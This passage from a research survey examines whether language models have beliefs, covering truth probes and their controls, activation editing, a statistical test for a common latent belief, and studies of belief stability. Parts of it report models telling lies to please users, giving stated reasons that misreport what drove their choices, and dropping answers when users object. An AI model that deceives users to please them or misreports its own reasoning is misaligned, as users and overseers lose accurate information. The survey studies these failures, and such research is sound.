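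In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on factual questions. They used OLMo 2 because its training data is public, which let them check how often each subject appeared in it. On subjects that appeared exactly once, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a probe scored 84 per cent at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68 per cent correctly, and the probe still scored 84 per cent.

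Ye and colleagues conclude that the gap narrows with scale but warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Random guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy on questions with four options, and a probe can detect that an answer is wrong even if the model doesn't encode the right one. The change with scale is more informative than the 30-point difference in the smaller model because it compares each measure with itself at different scales.

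### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

The main objection to all these results is that the researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong. The probe might therefore learn the facts itself, or detect something that merely correlates with right answers.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on probe results in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. In a control task, the researcher assigns every word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The original result is convincing only if the probe does much better with the real labels than with the arbitrary ones.

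Gekhman and colleagues guarded against memorisation by testing the probe on facts that were not in its training set. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that no person who was the subject of a training question appeared as an answer in the test, or the other way round. Otherwise the probe could have learned about a marriage from a question about one partner and used it for a question about the other. Even with these precautions, a probe could still learn general patterns, such as what right answers tend to look like.

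When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many of the errors without looking inside the model. Names of spouses and companies offer fewer such clues, though the Volvo question has one.

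Another control is to train a probe on the activations of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, because the two models tended to get the same questions right. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

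This suggests that probes often detect how hard a question is. Difficulty can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they ranked answers to the same question, but another model's activations would be a good control there too. If a probe on Llama's activations ranked the candidate answers to the Volvo question as accurately as a probe on Gemma's, the ranking would be weak evidence of anything hidden in Gemma in particular.

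### Negated sentences and new kinds of statement

Many probes classify single statements instead of answers to a question, and researchers have long disagreed about whether these probes detect truth. Levinstein and Herrmann gave one reason for doubt in 2023, when they reported that accuracy dropped after they added negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences may respond to whether two things belong together, and "Paris is not the capital of France" still connects Paris with France.

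Their results came from early probes and models, and later work has narrowed the conclusion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of layer also matters. Probes trained on affirmative sentences reached nearly perfect accuracy on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, they classified negated statements well.

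A probe's failure on negated sentences may mean that the researchers probed the wrong layer, not that the model has no representation of truth. A probe tested only on affirmative sentences is still poor evidence of such a representation, because it can score nearly perfectly on them in a layer where it labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

Probes also have to work on kinds of statement they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect lies told to please the user. Training on all the types together produced a probe that worked on all of them. We therefore can't use a probe trained only on plain facts to check whether a model contains the correct answer when it agrees with a user who is wrong.

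Changing the format of the text can mislead a probe too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used probes to test whether models believed false facts that researchers had implanted in them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes indicated strong belief, but they also gave high readings for the original model, which had no implanted facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe that works well on several sets of statements may still track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

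### Information the model has and information it uses

Even a perfect probe would only show that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their hand, but that information plays no role in how the hand grips a cup. Similarly, something in the activations may reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones without affecting the model's output.

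Editing the activations, as Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, can reveal whether the model uses the information. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) bases its definition of competence on this idea. If a model is competent at making verbs agree with their subjects, editing its representation of whether the subject is singular or plural should change the verb, but editing its representation of an extra phrase after the subject, such as "a genus of apes", should not.

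On this approach, a model that gets the verb right by relying on the extra phrase is not competent, however good its answers are. But the method can miss information that a model does use. Davies and colleagues describe experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from the early layers of the model BERT, and later layers often recovered it. So if deleting information doesn't change the output, the researchers may not have deleted all of it.

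### An edit that changes the answers

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) changed models' answers by editing the models' activations. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The two probes' predictions often differed, even though both were based on the same activations. For each question, they calculated the smallest edit that would make the second probe's scores match the first's, applied it, and let the model continue.

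On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the edit raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7 to 73.5 per cent, close to the 76.3 per cent scored by the probe for the correct option. The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen3 14B, improved from 71.6 to 77.7 per cent.

The experiment is good evidence that the edited activations influence the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model believed the right answer all along. When the unedited model chose the wrong option, whatever the first probe detected did not determine its answer. The edit connected that information to the answer, using a probe trained on the correct answers.

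That probe may also have learned patterns in the test's answers. In another test, which looks for social bias, the correct option for about half of the questions is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose it 13 to 27 per cent of the time, while the probe chose it 38 to 51 per cent of the time. A probe could achieve much of this increase by learning that "undetermined" is often correct, without detecting any belief about the people in a particular question. This would also help explain why probes trained on one test often helped little on another, although some transferred between similar tests.

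Researchers could check this by training the first probe on deliberately wrong answers and repeating the edit. If the model moved towards the wrong answers just as readily, the edit would show that researchers can control the output, but it would be equally good evidence that the model holds a false belief as that it holds a true one.

Park and colleagues found almost no gap on most tests of factual knowledge. On science questions from two standard tests, the probe beat the models by at most 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't contradict *Inside-Out*, because their models only had to choose answers from a list. Hidden knowledge of facts, like the recall failures in Calderon and colleagues' study, may mainly affect answers that a model has to produce itself.

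### When the internal state would be a belief

An internal state should count as the model's belief only if it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and the probe that reads it passes the controls. Ranking the right answer above some alternatives is not enough. The 9 per cent of answers that the probe ranked first fit the condition of use least well, because the model never gave any of them in 1,000 attempts at an ordinary question.

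The state could still lead the model to reject wrong suggestions, as people often do when a name is on the tip of their tongue. In the Volvo case, however, Gemma's probability of calling the answer correct was over 90 per cent for each of "Volvo Buses", "Volvo", "BMW Group" and "BMW". It would probably agree with a user who suggested BMW just as it would with one who suggested Volvo. The probe's ranking is some evidence that Gemma encodes a connection between the B58 and Volvo, but saying that Gemma believes Volvo makes the B58 would go too far.

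We would have much stronger evidence that Gemma believed Volvo Buses made the bus if it answered "BMW" to the open question but rejected BMW and accepted Volvo Buses whenever someone proposed either maker. Researchers could then edit the state that the probe reads to favour BMW, without directly editing the activations that select the answer. If Gemma then accepted BMW and rejected Volvo Buses, it would be using that state to judge who made the bus, and we could reasonably treat its first answer as a failure to express what it believed.

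## Testing whether one belief lies behind many answers

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs from its answers alone, without probes or edits. If one belief lies behind many of the answers, some of them should be enough to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The test can find a common belief behind answers that look inconsistent, but it can also fail to find one.

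### One number behind sixteen answers

Each case in the study gives the model some evidence and a yes-or-no question. In one set of cases, the evidence is a patient's profile and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One patient is a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 who reports no high blood pressure or diabetes. The model has to give 16 answers about him, including the probability that he has the disease, whether to screen him for it, and whether to accept bets on it.

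Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. Nobody observes *z* directly. Each answer depends on *z* and on chance, and once *z* is fixed, the answers have nothing else in common. The test has three steps:

1. Use one group of patients to estimate how each kind of answer depends on *z*.
2. For a new patient, look at only some of the model's answers and work out which values of *z* would make them likely.
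3. Use those values to predict the remaining answers, then compare the predictions with what the model actually answered.

For a yes-or-no decision, the assumed relationship is:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *a* = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as accepting a bet. *α* captures how readily the model acts in general, and *β*, which must be positive, captures how sharply its choices respond to its belief. Stated probabilities vary at random around *z* and equal it on average, which puts *z* on the probability scale.

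In the example of the 60 yeses, a defender could choose the error rate after seeing the record. Here, the estimates of *α* and *β* come from other patients, so nobody can adjust them to explain away an awkward answer about this patient.

### Why the functions have to be simple

Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the functions that turn it into answers are flexible enough. Suppose a model answers 16 yes-or-no questions at random. We could write its answers as ones and zeros after a decimal point, as in 0.1011001110001011. One function reads the first digit to get the first answer, another reads the second, and so on. Every answer now depends on one number, but the number is just a record of the answers.

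Holding some answers back defeats this trick, because the first eight digits don't help predict the ninth. But a number can also predict answers well without being a degree of belief. A model might state higher probabilities of kidney disease for older patients, but accept bets on the disease only for middle-aged ones. The patient's age would predict both kinds of answer if the function for bets could rise and then fall. But someone who wants to win should not become less willing to bet on the disease as they grow more confident of it. Because *β* is positive, the model's probability of accepting a bet can only rise with *z*, so the formula can't fit this pattern.

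Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions. One let the relationship between *z* and the answers be curved, as long as it never decreased, and the other used two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better. The second result is more relevant to inconsistent answers. If a model relied on one state when it gave probabilities and on another when it placed bets, as a fragmented mind might, a second number should have improved the predictions. But it would not have helped much if the two states differed for only a few patients.

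### A stated 60 per cent and a refused bet

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, so at 60 per cent the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Anyone trying to maximise points should accept whenever the probability is above one third, so it looks as if the model doesn't believe its own estimate.

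Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is −1 and *β* is 2 for bets of this kind. If *z* is 0.6, logit(*z*) is ln(1.5), or about 0.405, and the right-hand side of the formula is −1 + 2 × 0.405 = −0.19. Converting this back into a probability gives 1 / (1 + *e*^0.19), or about 0.45, so the model accepts the bet about 45 per cent of the time. The same value of *z* produces stated probabilities that average 60 per cent, so one belief can lie behind both a stated probability of 60 per cent and a refusal to bet.

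The table compares this model with one that has the same *β* but an *α* of 1.39.

| Degree of belief, *z* | Chance of accepting if *α* = −1 | Chance of accepting if *α* = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 97% | over 99% |

The second model is equally likely to accept or refuse a bet when *z* is one third, the break-even point at those odds. For the first model, this happens when *z* is about 0.62. That threshold is too cautious for maximizing points, but the model's bets still depend on its belief in a regular way.

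This explanation can be tested because *α* and *β* are the same for every patient, so it can't account for every pattern of refusals. Suppose the model usually refused the bet for patients it rated at 60 per cent but usually accepted it for patients it rated at 30. No value of *α* would make it more likely to accept at the lower probability, so this pattern would count against a common belief.

Smolin and Wilder mention that a model might be so cautious because it is averse to risk, in which case its refusal reflects its preferences and not its beliefs. One could test this with the scenarios in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which presents the same threshold as a bet, an insurance policy and several other decisions. For a threshold of one third, the bet risks 100 to gain 200, and the insurance costs 100 and pays out 300. Someone averse to risk would bet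 only at a probability above one third but would buy the insurance at a probability below it. If a model accepted both only at probabilities above one third, a general reluctance to say yes would be a better explanation than risk aversion.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Besides the patients, Smolin and Wilder used games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each of the three domains had 500 cases. The model answered each question in a separate conversation and gave its reasoning before its answer.

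Of the 16 answers, three reported a probability: one as a number, one as a choice between ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 responded to four thresholds, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of 20 per cent, for example, the prompt might state that the model should screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of having the disease, that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person, or that a bet on the disease wins 4 points or loses 1.

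The main analysis used the three reports to predict all the decisions, and the decisions to predict all the reports. It measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released in 2026. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Concordance was much lower for less capable models.

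Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, in which they predicted kinds of decision that they had not used to fit the formula. For this, they used a single *α* and *β* for all three ways of presenting a threshold, and replaced logit(*z*) with logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*), where *τ* is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then fit the formula to two presentations and predict the third, do the same with the three domains, or do both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they were considerably worse than in the main analysis. The accurate predictions for the most capable models are particularly hard to explain if a model has a separate habit for each kind of question, because its habit for one kind would not help predict its answers to another.

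For the best models, the probability stated as a number had, by itself, over 90 per cent of the predictive success above chance that all the other answers had combined. So if such a model contradicts itself about a case, asking it for a probability is a good way to find out what it believes.

Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but turn them into decisions differently depending on how the decision is presented. This performance explanation has some support, because the presentation is easy to identify in advance and shifts decisions in a consistent direction. But *z* also predicts weaker models' answers less well in general, so much of their inconsistency remains unexplained. In the strongest models, the differences between presentations mostly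 disappeared.

### What the number might represent

One possible objection is that the answers have a common cause outside the model. Anyone would think that an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure was likely to have kidney disease. If 16 doctors each took a different question and answered it for every patient, a single number per patient would probably predict many of their answers too, even though the answers came from different minds. The number would measure how strong the evidence looks to a typical doctor.

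A useful control would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. This is the same idea as training a probe on a different model's activations. If the other model's probabilities predicted the decisions just as well, *z* would reflect the patients more than the model.

Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments provides a partial answer. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Stated probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. The patient's profile was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.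 Something the model had concluded in its reasoning influenced both answers.

They also tested whether *z* left out anything the model knew about the patient. If it did, the patients the model chose to screen should have the disease more often than other patients with the same *z*. For highly capable models, the screening decisions added very little information about who had the disease beyond what *z* provided.

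Even if *z* is a belief, the model forms it from the 70-year-old man's profile in the prompt rather than recalling a stored belief. It uses general knowledge from training, such as the fact that diabetes can damage the kidneys, but we have no reason to think it already believed anything about this man. The test therefore supports a common cause behind the answers, but doesn't show that the cause lasts longer than the conversation.

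To adapt the test to stored beliefs, researchers could replace the patients with several hundred statements like the one about Oasis and the Boardwalk, half of them false but equally plausible, and give the model no evidence. The model would state a probability for each statement, bet on it, and decide whether to correct it in a draft article. If some of these answers predicted the others, their common cause would have to be in the model's parameters. The answers to predict could include the model's answer to the reversed question, scored as right or wrong. If *z* predicted every other answer but not that one, the result would support the view that the model has the belief but something specific to the direction of the question interferes with its answer. It would support this view only for beliefs of this type in general, since a good fit over hundreds of statements doesn't guarantee a good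 fit for any particular one.

### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

Models are less informative when asked to explain a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs. Each drug was low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it, and neither was better on all four attributes. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

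They then estimated a weight for each attribute from the model's choices on 400 problems. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for durability. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety, and otherwise equal. The total in favour of A is 1.5 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 0.7, which corresponds to a 67 per cent chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so on this account it is the real reason.

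On new problems, the estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices. The attribute the model named matched the one identified from the weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement came from close calls. The named attribute differed from the estimated one in 42 per cent of cases when two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11 per cent when one clearly contributed more.

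Freedman and Toni hid attributes to test whether the estimated weights or the model's own explanation gave the more accurate account of its choices. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, hiding the attribute that the weights identified changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute that the model had named. The weights were therefore the better guide to what influenced the choice, though the model's explanation had some value.

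This limits what we can learn by asking a model to explain its inconsistent answers. If its explanation is that it always knew about Oasis and the Boardwalk but misread the question, we need to check that like any other explanation. Stated probabilities did much better in Smolin and Wilder's study, perhaps because answering a question about a patient's health doesn't require self-knowledge.

The choices were also less stable than one might expect from the 80.4 per cent. When GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-14B and the other models were given the same problem several times, sometimes with the options or attributes in a different order, two choices agreed about 73 per cent of the time on average. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have only a weak form of belief, made up of tendencies that hold within a narrow type of decision. These tendencies are closer to preferences between attributes than to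 a belief about a fact, so the study is better evidence of how far to trust a model's explanations than of whether the model has a stored belief.

### A secret choice that changes while the answers agree

Consistent answers can also be misleading. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. They gave a model a list of ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. In a second version, the list contained ten things instead of numbers.

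After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation so far and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The main game continued without this question, so they could track the secret choice without reminding the model of it.

Suppose 48 and 71 are both on the list, and the model says yes when asked if its number is above 40. In the copied conversation, it says the number is 48, but after the next question, it says 71. Since 71 is also above 40, no answer in the game was wrong, but the number behind the answers has changed.

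This happened in nearly every game. The table shows the results for models that did not reason before answering.

| Model | Turns on which the number changed | Number games with contradictory answers | Turns on which the thing changed | Games about things with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
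| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

GPT-4o never contradicted itself in either version, even though its secret choice changed in every game. DeepSeek-v3.1 changed its number about as often but contradicted itself in most of the number games. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A second experiment with the number game suggests that training a model to give consistent answers does little to stabilise its choice of number, and vice versa. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 in different ways. One kind of training reduced the share of games with contradictions from 100 to 14 per cent, but the model's chosen number still changed on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 37 per cent before. Another kind reduced the changes to 14 per cent of turns, but every game still contained a contradiction.

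GPT-4o could give consistent answers without remembering any choice, by reading its earlier answers in the conversation and picking a number that fitted them whenever it needed one. The changes stopped being a problem when the researchers put the chosen target in the text for the model to read. So it may be wrong to say that the model kept changing its mind, because it may never have settled on a number.

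Someone could reply that the model had a stable choice and only failed to report it in the copied conversation. But they would presumably have accepted the answers as evidence of a stable choice if the model had named the same number every time, so they would need some other evidence of the hidden number, such as a pattern in the model's activations that stayed the same throughout the game and predicted its answers.

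The results show that agreement between answers in one conversation is weak evidence of a lasting belief, since the model's earlier answers are in its context. If a model names the Boardwalk by chance as the place where Oasis first played, it may repeat that answer only for consistency with the first. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by asking each question in a separate conversation. The results don't show that models lack stable beliefs about facts. Where Oasis first played doesn't depend on the model's choice, and training could have fixed the answer in its parameters.

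### How well a belief holds up

Two beliefs can seem equally strong when we ask about each separately, even if one is much easier to disturb. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, so its belief about Oslo is easier to disturb.

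They define the stability of a belief *P* by comparing it with every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve:

stability of *P* = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (total number of statements *x*)

Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. If there are 1,250 such statements *x*, and Pr(*P* | *x*) stays above *t* for 1,100 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

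Models don't output these probabilities, so Dies and colleagues estimated them with probes. One probe sorted statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgment. Another read the activations for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They applied the probes to 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

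Most of the statements about cities are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India, for example, is no reason to doubt that Paris is in France. So when the estimated probability of *P* drops below the threshold given an unrelated statement, the model isn't revising its belief sensibly. Either irrelevant text easily disturbs its support for *P*, or the probe works less well on longer sentences. The stability scores also depended considerably on the estimation method, although two methods ranked beliefs broadly similarly.

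To see whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues asked each model whether a statement was true and then expressed doubt three times without giving any evidence. One of the replies was "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each reply, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its original answer, then averaged the sizes of the changes, whether up or down. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and then to 0.60, the changes would be 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, and the average would be 0.15. The model would have given the same answer throughout, because the probability never fell below a half.

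In pairs of beliefs with almost the same probability but different stability, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 settings (83.3 per cent). A setting is one model in one domain. If stability made no difference and the settings were independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 29,000 times. But the settings aren't independent, since the same models and statements appear in several of them.

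The effect was also small, with a median difference in movement of between 0.011 and 0.026, depending on the domain. In 24 of the 36 settings, the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, so those results are compatible with no difference. The interval was entirely positive in 11 settings and entirely negative in one. Stability probably helps to predict which answers will waver, but not well enough to predict what will happen to a particular belief.

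### Revised beliefs and failed expressions

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, it may have changed its belief, or it may have kept the belief and failed to express it. Whether the change was reasonable is a separate question. A user's doubt is at best weak evidence that Oasis made their debut somewhere else, but a model that changed its mind for a bad reason, as people sometimes do, would still have a new belief. Dies and colleagues point out that resistance to change isn't always good, because a model that held on to a mistake despite all evidence would be very unreliable despite being very stable.

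Smolin and Wilder's formula suggests a way to tell a revised belief from a failure to express one. A revised belief is a change in *z*, so it should affect every answer that depends on *z*. If the model only failed to express its belief, *z* stayed the same and something changed the relationship between *z* and one kind of answer. Suppose a model starts out 90 per cent sure that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and says 30 per cent after the user objects. With the same illustrative values as before, *α* = −1 and *β* = 2, its bets should be as follows.

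| Situation | Stated probability | Chance of accepting a bet on the Boardwalk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 90% | 97% |
| After the objection, belief revised (*z* = 0.3) | 30% | 6% |
| After the objection, belief unchanged (*z* = 0.9) | 30% | 97% |

As with the history of Manchester venues, the bet should be for somebody other than the user who objected. The experimenter could also copy the conversation after the objection, as Luo and colleagues did, and ask a different question in each copy, so that the model can't adjust its later answers to match its first one.

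The results might be less clear-cut than those in the table. If the model accepted the bet about half the time, the objection might have both weakened its belief and made it more reluctant to disagree. Researchers would then need several different bets and decisions to estimate how much of the change was in *z*. If the answers after the objection no longer predicted one another at all, it would be hard to say that the model had either kept or replaced its belief.

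Since the parameters stay fixed, the model would start from the Boardwalk again in a new conversation. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish between the model and an instance of it, which is the model together with a particular text. An instance can stop believing something the model has stored, and it can form beliefs about a patient the model has never encountered.

This distinction applies to repeated runs too. In the experiment on reasoning, different trains of thought about the same case led to different stated probabilities, and the decisions matched those probabilities to some extent. If one run concludes that the kidney patient has a 10 per cent chance of disease, another concludes 40 per cent, and each decides accordingly, each answer may accurately express what that instance believed at the end of its reasoning. A performance explanation would attribute one of the answers to interference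 with a belief that both runs shared, but they may not have shared one.
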